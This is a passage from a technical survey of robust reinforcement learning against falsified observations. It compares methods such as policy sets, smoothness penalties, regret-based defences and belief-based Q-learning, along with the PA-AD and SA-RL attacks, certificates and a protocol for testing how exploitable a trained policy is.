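A policy trained for the worst case can perform poorly when the attack is weak or absent. Liu and colleagues therefore train several policies in advance and let the agent choose among them as it gains experience. They measure success by regret, the difference between what the agent earned over many episodes and what the best single policy would have earned against the same adversaries.

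If that comparison includes every possible policy, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks at a practical rate in all environments. Liu and colleagues instead build a small set of non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mix of the others does at least as well against every adversary. They start with one policy and a tolerance, then extend the set as follows.

1. Train a new agent policy together with an adversary, so that the new policy beats the best existing one against that adversary by as much as possible.
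2. Add the new policy and repeat, until the advantage falls below the tolerance or the set reaches its maximum size.

The adversary in step 1 looks for conditions in which the existing set has no good response, rather than trying to minimise the agent's return. With exact optimisation, the process ends after finitely many rounds, with a set that is within the tolerance of the best possible response to every adversary. The practical version uses gradient steps on a simpler objective, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

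After deployment, the agent draws one policy for each episode. It then raises or lowers the policies' weights according to the returns, using a standard algorithm called EXP3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each episode lasts $H$ steps, the expected average regret after $T$ episodes with $K$ policies is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}} + \text{gap},$$

where the gap is the most the agent can lose by being restricted to the set. With five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is $0.2H$, a fifth of the largest possible return. Reducing it to $0.01H$ takes about 322,000 episodes. In the experiments, the agent reliably found its best policy within 800.

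Low regret also guarantees the agent a minimum average return against strong attacks. Some policy earns at least the value of the game against every adversary, so the best policy in hindsight does too, and the agent's average return is at least that value minus its average regret. However, Liu and colleagues consider only adversaries whose reports depend on the current state and the time step. An adversary that identifies the agent's policy from its actions, as in the car game, can push the agent's average return much further below the value of the game.

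A small set of policies isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies has a gap of at least 1/4. With $H = 20$ steps, a smaller gap requires more than a million policies. On the MuJoCo robots, three policies were enough to beat the baselines under the PA-AD attack, and the main results use five.

| Robot | Best baseline, no attack | Policy set, no attack | Best baseline, PA-AD | Policy set, PA-AD |
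|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The set performed best in every column of this comparison, though it had the advantage of adapting to an attacker that didn't change. On Walker2d, it earned 51% more than the best baseline even without an attack, so much of its lead there probably comes from better walking in general. In further tests on Ant, where the attack switched on and off, the set still had a higher average return than the baselines. Training the set took about twice as long as training the baselines that Liu and colleagues compared it with.

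*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the pure worst case in another way. It trains a single agent but restricts the attacks so that they preserve some of the reward the agent can earn.

### Which method to use

If simulated steps are scarce or slow, an off-policy method such as VALT is a good first choice, with a smoothness penalty alone as the baseline. Never updating the adversary takes even less computation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) does this by falsifying part of each training batch with attacks computed against a frozen, previously trained policy. The agent then never faces an attack aimed at its current weaknesses, so this is a poor substitute for a learned adversary if a real attacker could study the finished agent. GRAD takes more computation than either method, and is most worth trying if alternating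 training keeps producing agents that defeat the latest adversary but lose to earlier ones.

Online selection suits disturbances that stay much the same for hundreds of episodes, provided that the agent's operator can measure the return after each episode and tolerate some bad ones at the start. It is unsuitable for a self-driving car, which can't safely try five policies on a motorway to find the best one. It is also unsuitable if a single successful attack would be a disaster, because regret measures only average performance. In those cases, the agent needs one policy, or a fixed mix of policies, with a high robust value from the first episode.

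Memory is most likely to be worthwhile when the best action can differ for the same reported observation, or when errors persist long enough for the agent to notice them. Zhang and colleagues' results favour a recurrent agent in alternating training, but a memoryless SAC agent can do better than a recurrent PPO one, so the choice of learning algorithm may matter more. If the agent has memory or mixes several policies, its adversary should have memory too, both in training and in tests. Otherwise, the agent may rely on hiding information that an adversary with memory could infer from its first few actions.

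None of these methods provides an upper bound on the value of the game, so a developer can use returns on MuJoCo to rank agents but not to measure how far any of them is from an equilibrium. The developer can get some idea of that distance by training the same networks on a smaller version of the problem that HSVI can solve. For that version, the developer can compute both the agent's robust value and the value of the game, and the difference between them is the error that remains after training.

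## Training for robustness without solving the game

Several popular methods train the agent towards a simpler goal than finding an equilibrium, such as reacting little to small changes in its observations. This usually takes less computation than training two players against each other, but a policy can achieve the simpler goal and still have a low robust value.

### Smoothness

An adversary can do little harm to an agent that acts in almost the same way whichever report it gets. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. Let $d$ be the largest difference that a false report can make to the agent's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance:

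$$d = \max_{s}\, \max_{o \in B(s)} \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\pi_1(a \mid s) - \pi_1(a \mid o)\big|.$$

With two actions, $d$ is just the largest change in the probability of either one. A short argument shows how $d$ limits the loss.

1. Picture two copies of the environment that start in the same state, one with true reports and one with the worst adversary. While the copies stay together, we can match the agent's random choices so that it takes the same action in both with probability at least $1-d$.
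2. The chance that the copies first separate at step $t$ is therefore at most $d$.
3. After that, each reward can differ by at most $2\max|R|$, so the returns differ by at most $2\gamma^t \max|R|/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Adding up over all $t$, the expected loss is at most $2d\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Zhang and colleagues used an existing theorem about the returns of two similar policies, and stated the result as a loss of at most $\alpha d$, with

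$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ with rewards up to 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800. (The printed constant is slightly too small. The 1 in the brackets should be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives 20,000, the same as the argument above.)

If returns are at most 100, the bound is informative only when $d$ is below about 0.5%. For a robot that draws its actions from a normal distribution, that requires that no false report shift the average action by more than about 1.3% of a standard deviation. For a deterministic policy, $d$ is either 0 or 1, so one changed action anywhere makes the bound useless.

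A better proof could not tighten the bound above by much. Suppose a car earns 1 per step until it makes a wrong move, after which it earns nothing. If false reports raise the chance of a wrong move from 0 to 0.1% per step, the expected return falls from 100 to about 91. The argument above, adjusted for rewards that are never negative, bounds the loss at 10, just above the actual loss of about 9.

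The bound also limits only a policy's loss relative to the same policy's reward without an adversary. An agent that ignores its observations has $d = 0$ and loses no reward to the adversary, even if its reward is low.

### The penalty and its results

To make a policy smoother, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective. For PPO, where the network outputs an average action $\mu$ and the noise has a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

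$$\tfrac12 \sum_{s} \max_{o \in B(s)} \big(\mu(o) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(o) - \mu(s)\big).$$

The sum runs over the states the agent visits in training, whereas the bound depends on the most sensitive state. Ordinary gradient ascent can't find the worst report for a state if it starts from the true state, because the slope of the penalty is zero there. One version of the method adds noise to the gradient steps. Another uses a convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. Agents that learn action values get a different penalty, which applies when a false report could make another action look better than the one they would choose after a true report.

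The next table gives average returns from 2020, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d | Walker2d, attacked | Humanoid | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 4,620 | 914 | 5,271 | 884 |
| PPO, half of steps attacked | 174 | 42 | −11 | −12 | 234 | 98 |
| Penalty, noisy gradient | 3,523 | 1,403 | 4,912 | 2,468 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
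| Penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 | 1,224 | 4,487 | 2,076 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The second row shows naive adversarial training, which collapsed even without an attack. Its training attack searched for the report with the lowest estimated state value. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong target, because the value of a reported state differs from the value of acting on that report. The collapse is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, and alternating training with learned adversaries worked a year later. The penalty has lasted better than the agents in the table, since researchers still build on it or compare newer methods with it.

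The convex relaxation can also certify individual actions by proving that no allowed attack could change them. With changes of up to 1/255 of the range per pixel, it certified the action for every frame the agent met in Pong and Freeway, but only 47.5% of actions in RoadRunner. An uncertified action can take the agent to a state it has never visited, which is why Zhang and colleagues considered a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks.

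*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes *SortRL*, which builds the limit into the network instead of adding a penalty. It uses a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any input. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$ and the best action's score leads by at least $2\epsilon$, no attack can alter the choice. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and scores of 0.50 and 0.45, the higher score can fall only to 0.48 and the lower can rise only to 0.47. The network needs no search for attacks, but it handles only discrete actions. It also needs a conventional agent as a teacher, because its layers require a kind of normalisation that fails when the mix of observations keeps changing, as it does in reinforcement learning.

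No design can provide such a lead everywhere if the states form a continuous range and the policy uses more than one action. The policy has to switch actions somewhere, and near the switch the adversary can decide which action the agent takes.

### If false reports never changed the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that such states are rare enough to leave out. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best possible return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when all reports are honest. Their consistency assumption is that

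$$\arg\max_a Q^*(o,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } o \in B(s),$$

where $B(s)$ contains all states within $\epsilon$ of $s$. In words, every state that the adversary can report has exactly the same best actions as the true one.

Under this assumption, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state, and it is the ordinary optimal policy for honest reports. This is because, whatever the adversary sends, the policy picks an action that is also best in the true state. It therefore earns as much as it would without an adversary, and no policy can earn more.

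*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the assumption into the game by removing from $B(s)$ every reported state whose best actions differ from those in $s$. The theorem then holds by construction, but for a weaker adversary.

In an example from Kaplowitz and colleagues, the adversary can report either of two states, s1 and s2, as the other. The actions' rewards are reversed between the two states, and actions don't affect what happens next. The best action differs between the states, so the assumption fails in both. An agent that trusts the reports picks the wrong action every time the adversary lies. The 2025 version would forbid those lies. The assumption also fails in the three-state game, where the policy that follows from it has a robust value of 0 from every state.

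The toy road is a milder test. Suppose the adversary can report any cell within one cell of the agent's true cell. The best action is to move right in the three left-hand cells, stay in the centre and move left in the three right-hand cells. The assumption holds in the four outer cells and fails in the middle three, but the centring policy starts in the middle and stays there, and its return from the centre falls from 10 to 5.5.

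If the states are continuous and form one connected region, the assumption can hold exactly only if the same actions are best in every state. We can move from any state to any other in steps shorter than $\epsilon$, and the assumption requires the best actions to stay the same at each step.

Li and colleagues do not claim that it always holds exactly. They prove that the exceptions lie within $\epsilon$ of a tie between actions or of a jump in $Q^*$, and estimate that these states make up about $\epsilon^n$ of a space with $n$ dimensions. The estimate is right if the ties and jumps are isolated points, but the boundary between two actions is usually a surface. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$ in every coordinate, the states within $\epsilon$ of a single point make up one ten-billionth of the cube, while those within $\epsilon$ of a flat surface across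 the middle make up 10%. Any controller that keeps a vehicle centred will also spend much of its time near such a surface.

The assumption is more believable for small changes to pixels, which rarely make one position in a game look like another. In four Atari games, agents trained with Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN, scored almost the same with and without an attack. The assumption is less believable when the adversary shows the agent real screens from other states, as in the Freeway game solved with HSVI.

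The same work also offers an explanation, which doesn't need the assumption, of why ordinary Q-learning is fragile. Standard training reduces the average error in the estimated values. A network could choose correctly in 99.9% of states and still choose wrongly somewhere within $\epsilon$ of every state, where an adversary can find the mistake. Li and colleagues constructed a problem in which this can happen however small the average error is. But if the largest error is small enough, only states near a true change in the best action are vulnerable. CAR-DQN therefore trains on an approximation of the largest error, and the 2025 work adds CAR-PPO, which applies the idea to policies.

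### Keeping track of the possible states

When false reports do change the best action, an agent can prepare for every true state that could have produced the report it receives. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) does this with a table of action values $Q(s,a)$ for true states, which the agent can see during training but not afterwards. Since $B$ depends on distance, $B(o)$ is also the set of states that could have produced report $o$.

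1. Set all values to 0.
2. For each report $o$, let the agent choose the action with the best worst case, $\pi_1(o) = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in B(o)} Q(s,a)$.
3. In each true state, let the adversary send the report that leads to the action with the lowest value there.
4. Let the agent act, with some random exploration, and record the reward $R$ and the next true state $s'$.
5. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards $R + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the agent's response to the adversary's report in $s'$. Return to step 2.

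The agent can also use its history to rule out states. If $M_t$ is the set of states still possible at time $t$, then $M_{t+1}$ contains the states that the agent could reach from $M_t$ with its latest action and that could have produced the new report. The agent uses $M_t$ in place of $B(o)$ in step 2. On the toy road with errors of up to one cell, a first report of 0 leaves cells −1, 0 and 1. If the car stays put and the next report is 1, only cells 0 and 1 remain, but the adversary can prevent this by reporting 0 again, which leaves all three cells possible.

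Sun and Zheng call this set a belief, although it contains no probabilities. Omitting them is safer in one respect, because the set always contains the true state, whatever strategy the adversary uses. But an agent that ignores probabilities may give up a lot of reward to guard against an unlikely state, and this agent never randomises. In the three-state game with an unknown start, the set always contains all three states, so the agent repeats one action forever. It can guarantee at most 33 from every state, while a random choice among three plans guarantees about 66.

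The values may never settle, because a change in the values can change the policy, which changes the values again. For a closely related algorithm with known rewards and transitions, Sun and Zheng proved that the long-run loss, compared with the best return without an attack, is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ grows with the size of the permitted error, the number of states, and how sharply rewards and transitions vary between nearby states. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 19,900, so this bound is about as hard to use as the one for smoothness.

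For larger problems, neural networks approximate the set. One version, BP-DQN, predicts several possible states from the history. Another, DP-DQN, handles games played from pixels, using a diffusion model trained on clean screens to remove whatever the adversary added.

In a continuous grid world with large position errors, BP-DQN earned 176 under a gradient-based attack, while a Q-learning agent with the smoothness penalty earned −100. Pessimism alone earned −71 and state prediction alone earned 46, so both parts were necessary there. In Pong, against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning that could change each pixel by up to 15/255, DP-DQN scored 19.3 out of a possible 21, while the penalised agent scored −20. Cleaning the screens alone scored 18.8 and pessimism alone scored −21, so cleaning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. These scores are averages over only ten episodes.

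The cleaning works because random-looking pixel changes produce screens that the game could never show. It offers no protection against an adversary who presents a real screen from another state. Sun and Zheng left open whether an attacker could manipulate the agent's set of possible states. The method performs slightly worse when there is no attack, and the diffusion model slows the agent down.

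### Minimising the loss from deception

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, minimise regret. Here that means the return a policy would earn if its first observation $o$ and all later ones were true, minus what it earns under attack:

$$\min_{\pi_1} \max_{\pi_2} \big[ V^{\pi_1}(o) - V^{\pi_1, \pi_2}(o) \big].$$

(Liu and colleagues, who choose among policies after deployment, use the word for a shortfall against the best single policy.) Minimising this quantity directly is impractical, because the worst case has to cover every possible adversary and the problem doesn't break down into one-step problems as ordinary Q-learning does. Belaire and colleagues therefore add up the reward that a false observation could cost at each single step. They call the total cumulative contradictory expected regret (CCER):

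$$\delta(o,a) = R(o,a) - \min_{s \in B(o)} R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{o'}\Big[\min_{a'} \delta(o',a')\Big].$$

The simplest of their three algorithms, RAD-DRN, learns $\delta$ in the way that Q-learning learns values.

1. Observe $o$ in an environment without attacks, and usually take the action with the lowest estimated $\delta$.
2. Compute the one-step regret by comparing the reward with the lowest one the same action would earn in a neighbouring state.
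3. Store the step, and move the estimate towards the one-step regret plus $\gamma$ times the lowest estimate at the next observation.
4. After training, learn when to take this low-regret action and when to take the one with the highest expected return, by maximising the return minus a multiple of the regret.

The last step matters because low regret alone can be a bad goal. In the two-state car game, driving straight earns 1 in the lane and 0.1 on the shoulder, so a driver in the lane can lose 0.9 at every step. Turning off loses at most 0.5 once, and after that a car that drives straight on the shoulder can lose nothing more. The policy with the lowest CCER therefore leaves the lane and stays on the shoulder. It earns 1.4 starting in the lane and 1 starting on the shoulder, the same as an agent that trusts its reports earns against the worst adversary.

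RAD-PPO uses CCER in PPO. RAD-CHT trains both the agent and adversaries in levels. Both players start with random policies, and at each later level, each responds to a weighted mix of the other's policies from earlier levels. This resembles keeping a population of policies, but the weights come from a fixed formula instead of from solving a game.

The table shows average scores on a simulated motorway, where the agent has to stay in the fast lane without colliding. RADIAL, like the smoothness penalty, is meant to stop false observations from changing the agent's action. WocaR adds an estimate of the worst-case return to the training objective.

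| Agent | No attack | Trained adversary | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

In another motorway test, the adversary attacked only at selected moments. Only 5% of its attempts changed RADIAL's action, but RADIAL's score dropped from about 22 to 4.2. Against RAD-CHT, 60% of attempts succeeded, yet it still scored 20.1. An agent that leaves itself room on the road can be fooled and still score well, but smoothness training does not encourage agents to leave that room.

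The advantage was smaller in other tests. On Hopper, under an attack that tries to change the action as much as possible, RAD-CHT earned 2,910 and RADIAL 2,401. Under a gradient-based attack, RADIAL led narrowly, 3,070 to 3,055. The main robot tests used attacks that look one step ahead, so they are weaker evidence than the motorway results about robustness to an adversary that plans. In Pong, RAD-DRN scored 14 against a trained adversary, while WocaR scored 18.7. Most actions in Pong bring the same immediate reward, so the one-step differences CCER measures are nearly always zero, even when a mistake will lose the point later.

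Belaire and colleagues argue against training purely for the worst case, partly because a policy with the best worst case may sacrifice ordinary performance to guard against an attack that never comes. This is a disagreement about goals, and the better choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

Agents trained against one adversary can also fail against others. On Hopper, the score of an agent produced by alternating training with PA-AD fell from 3,449 to 1,564 under random errors, while RAD-PPO's barely changed, from 3,473 to 3,415. This is evidence that the worst-case training was poor, not that worst-case performance is a bad goal. The worst adversary could have produced the same random errors, so the first agent's robust value at this error size was about 1,564 or less. The errors were also twice as large as in the 2020 Hopper tests.

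### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Worst-case training can also fail because the adversary is too strong for the agent to learn anything. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. If the adversary destroys the agent's observations there, the agent never succeeds and gets no signal to learn from. On open ground, the same attack might do little harm.

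The proposed remedy is to adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. After any state and action, the best policy against the attack must still be able to earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \lambda\,(Q_{\text{honest}} - Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{honest}}$ is the best return without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best return against the strongest one, and $\lambda$ is a chosen share between 0 and 1. If these returns are 100 and 20 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach.

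$\lambda$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent will prefer a safer route if the gain in the worst case is more than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the loss in normal conditions. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a detour that loses 10 in normal conditions has to gain more than 15 in the worst case.

When observations are falsified, finding the best return against an attack means solving a POMDP, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best policy. A critic network estimates the copy's return under attacks of different sizes. At each step, the algorithm finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that preserves the required share of the return, then draws the actual size at random so that it rarely exceeds that limit.

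The experiments cover one robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. The researchers started from a trained SAC agent and continued training for 30 million steps. Setting $\lambda = 0.6$ gave the best results. Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well only near that size. Choosing sizes uniformly at random protected agents against a wider range of attacks, but agents trained with the adaptive method earned more reward at every attack size tested and without an attack. All of these agents were trained and tested against attacks that follow the critic's gradient, so the results don't show how the adaptive agent would do against an adversary that plans several steps ahead.

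## Testing how exploitable a trained policy is

When an attack fails to lower a policy's return, the policy may be robust or the attack may be weak. The return under any actual attack, $V_{\text{attack}}$, is only an upper bound on the policy's robust value, because the worst permitted adversary may do more damage. A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can push the return below some level $V_{\text{cert}}$, so that level is a lower bound. Subtracting the two bounds from the value of the game, $v$, gives

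$$v - V_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \text{exploitability} \;\le\; v - V_{\text{cert}}.$$

A successful attack can prove that a policy is exploitable, but only a certificate can prove that it isn't.

We can compute all of these quantities in the two-state car game. If both starting states are equally likely, $v$ is 5.5. The table shows what a tester would learn about the policy that trusts its reports.

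| Test | Return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 9.5 | at least 0 |
| Reports chosen by coin toss | 4.0 | at least 1.5 |
| Attack that minimises only the immediate reward | 2.5 | at least 3.0 |
| Worst attack | 1.2 | exactly 4.3 |
| Certificate | 0.43 | at most 5.07 |

The certificate comes from stopping the evaluation algorithm after three sweeps. The algorithm's values start at zero and no reward is negative, so the values approach the true ones from below and every sweep gives a lower bound on them.

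No robust value can exceed $v$, so a return above $v$ under attack proves that the tester hasn't found the worst attack. In large environments nobody knows $v$, but a policy that ignores its observations gives a lower bound that is easy to compute, because its robust value equals its ordinary return. In the car game, always driving straight earns 5.5, so a trained policy that earns less than 5.5 under attack is exploitable by at least the difference.

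Attack results alone can't rank two policies with certainty either, because the one with the higher return may just have faced a weaker adversary.

### Families of attack

One-step attacks treat each observation separately and search for the permitted report that changes the agent's action the most. Value-guided attacks search for the report that leads to the action with the lowest estimated return, so how well they account for later effects depends on the accuracy of the estimate. One of them, Robust Sarsa, first trains a value function that is insensitive to small changes in its input. A third family trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, and includes PA-AD and the 2021 learned adversary often called SA-RL.

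*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD and compared it with the other attacks, using agents trained without a defence. The value-guided attack in the table uses the agent's own value estimates for the two Atari games and Robust Sarsa for the two robots.

| Attack | Pong | RoadRunner | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 46,278 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
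| Random errors | 21 | 44,725 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Largest change in action | 15 | 36,074 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Value-guided | 14 | 5,765 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 20 | 43,615 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | −21 | 0 | −356 | −2,580 |

In Pong, the attacks could change each pixel by only 0.02% of its range. After the same number of training steps, PA-AD made the agent lose every point, while a tester who used only SA-RL would have thought the agent almost invulnerable. SA-RL has to learn to choose a whole image at each step, whereas PA-AD learns only which action to push the agent towards and leaves the image to a separate optimiser.

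Sun and colleagues proved that PA-AD finds the worst adversary if it solves both parts of its problem exactly. In practice it doesn't always find the worst adversary, since SA-RL did more damage on HalfCheetah. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's network.

One-step attacks have a weakness that more computation can't remove. In one grid that Qiaoben and colleagues constructed, the route to the worst outcome begins with the agent's own best move. In another, choosing when to attack doesn't help either. At a junction in that grid, the attack can push the agent from its best move to one particular alternative, but the trap lies in another direction, so the attack also needs to target the move that leads there.

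The Ant results also give a rough lower bound on exploitability. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2021 that earlier attacks made the robot stop, which earned a small positive return, while their trained adversary made it walk backwards. If a robot that ignores its observations and stands still also earns a small positive return, then $v$ is above zero and the undefended Ant agent's exploitability is at least 2,580.

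### Robust agents under stronger attacks

Sun and colleagues also attacked two kinds of agent that had looked robust. One was trained with the 2020 smoothness penalty, and the other combined that penalty with alternating training and an LSTM. In the table, "Earlier attacks" means whichever was most harmful among random errors, the one-step attack, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL.

| Agent | Robot | No attack | Earlier attacks | PA-AD |
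|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Hopper | 3,705 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | Walker2d | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| | Ant | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Alternating training | Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| | HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| | Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |

All eight agents lost more under PA-AD, but the loss ranged from 220 points to more than 3,800, and a tester couldn't have predicted its size from the earlier results.

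The newest attack isn't always the most harmful. A Hopper agent that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older SA-RL. They ranked agents by average return across attacks, which can give a different order from ranking by lowest return. On Walker2d, the smoothness agent has a higher average, 3,259 against 3,178, but a lower minimum. The average depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes, so the lowest return is the better measure.

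More recent agents show the same pattern. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) compared five training methods on four robots under six attacks, reporting the median of 17 agents trained with each method. PA-AD was the most harmful attack in 10 of the 20 combinations of method and robot, SA-RL in 7 and Robust Sarsa in 3. On Walker2d, the smoothness agent earned 4,875 without an attack and at least 4,833 under each of random errors, a value-guided attack and a one-step attack, but 997 under PA-AD.

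Li, Lv and colleagues' own method, BAR-PPO, had the highest worst-case return on every robot, though on Hopper it led the next best method by only 54 points. BAR-PPO trains the agent against an adversary that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, instead of one that minimises its return. They argue that training against the strongest adversary can get stuck at a policy that is robust but performs poorly, and that small changes don't improve. In a small game, this happened from about a third of starting policies.

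Two agents trained by the same method can also differ greatly. On Ant, the smoothness agent earned 2,355 under PA-AD in this comparison and −1,296 in the earlier one, with the same limit on errors. The attack was at least as strong in this comparison, where it reduced the undefended agent to −3,107, so the difference probably comes from how the agents were trained and tuned.

Nakanishi and colleagues also concluded that the smoothness methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, notes the same problem in image classification, where apparent robustness can depend strongly on how researchers test it.

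### What a certificate guarantees

The usual way to certify a large network is to add noise to its input. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the agent acts. The noise makes a true observation and a slightly false one hard to tell apart, which limits how much the adversary can change the distribution of returns. Suppose the noisy policy earns at least $x$ with probability $p$ when there is no attack. Under any attack of total size at most $B$, it still earns at least $x$ with probability at least

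$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the policy earns at least 80 in 95% of episodes and $B$ is half of $\sigma$, it will still do so in at least 87% of episodes under attack. If returns are never negative, its expected return is then at least 70. The tester has to estimate $p$ by running the policy, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

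The certificate applies to the noisy policy, which may earn less than the original. The limit $B$ also covers the whole episode, which makes it much stricter than it looks. In the usual HalfCheetah tests, the adversary can shift each of the 17 numbers in the observation by up to 0.15 at every step. That is a distance of up to 0.62 per step and, since squared distances add up, 19.6 over 1,000 steps. Even with $\sigma = 1$, more than six times the largest shift allowed to each number, the certified probability would fall from 95% to practically zero. Such certificates suit short episodes or attacks on a few steps, and can't confirm the robot results above.

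*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the mean return against attacks on either observations or actions. It also points out that the false report at one step can depend on what happened earlier, so the noise over a whole episode doesn't behave like noise added to one large image given to a classifier.

Some episodes can go badly even when the mean return is bounded, so *CROP* (2021) bounds a chosen percentile of the return as well as the mean. It also gives an absolute lower bound, obtained by smoothing each state separately. For a vehicle, a low percentile would usually be more informative than the mean.

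### A test protocol

A sound test of a trained policy needs at least the following steps.

1. Fix $B(s)$, the initial distribution $b$ and the horizon before training any adversary, and use the same ones for every agent.
2. Train the agent several times with different random seeds, and report the median result.
3. Train several adversaries against the agent, with different seeds and settings. Include the simpler attacks too, since they sometimes do the most harm.
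4. Give the adversaries memory if the agent has memory or chooses among several policies.
5. Run the most harmful attack again on new episodes, and report that return.
6. Apply the same procedure to a small game with a known solution, and check that it finds the known exploitability.

The choice of $B(s)$ affects $v$ as well as the policy's return. If $B(s)$ allows attacks that make the task unsolvable, every policy does badly, so a low return under attack doesn't show that the tested policy is exploitable. Testing several sizes of error makes such cases easier to recognise. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* raises the danger of unsolvable tasks in training.

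In 2021, Zhang and colleagues followed much of this protocol in their tests, and used recurrent adversaries for recurrent agents. But they used four simpler attacks to find the median agent for each method, and trained adversaries against that agent alone. Attacking all 21 agents as thoroughly would have required thousands of adversaries per method. However, the median agent under the simpler attacks may not be the median under trained adversaries.

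Step 5 runs the selected adversary on new episodes to remove the bias from choosing the lowest of many noisy averages. Suppose the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000, which is common on these robots. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of about 140. If a tester tried 200 equally strong adversaries, the lowest average would be about 390 points below the true mean by chance alone.

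The two-step game from Kaplowitz and colleagues is a good check on whether a test's adversaries have enough memory, and one possible policy to test is the coin-tossing agent. With memory on both sides, $v$ is 0 and this agent's robust value is −0.5, so its exploitability is 0.5. But every adversary without memory leaves it with exactly 0.25, so training more of them would not help. Since 0.25 is above $v$, the tester can tell that the test is flawed. In a large environment where $v$ is unknown, the same mistake could go unnoticed.

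### Warning signs

An attack that does no more harm than random errors of the same size is too weak to show that a policy is robust. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, Sun and colleagues measured the same average score, 34, without an attack, under random errors and under the SA-RL attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the smoothness agent earned 3,705 without an attack, 2,710 under random errors and 3,789 under a value-guided attack.

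A return that rises as $B(s)$ grows is also suspicious. Unless the difference is sampling error, the adversary missed attacks available to it, as in GRAD's tests of slowly changing errors.

A policy can lose little of its return under attack and still perform poorly, perhaps because it makes little use of its observations. When Li, Lv and colleagues trained an Ant agent directly against the strongest adversary, the worst attack reduced its return by less than 4%, from 1,709 to 1,648. An undefended agent earned 5,381 when it was not attacked. The smoothness agent lost 54% of its return in its worst test but still earned 2,355.

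One way to check whether an agent relies on its observations is to replace them with observations from an unrelated episode. If its return hardly changes, it isn't relying on them. Ignoring observations can be the best policy, as in the car game, where the agent should always drive straight, but then the test doesn't show how the agent handles false information.

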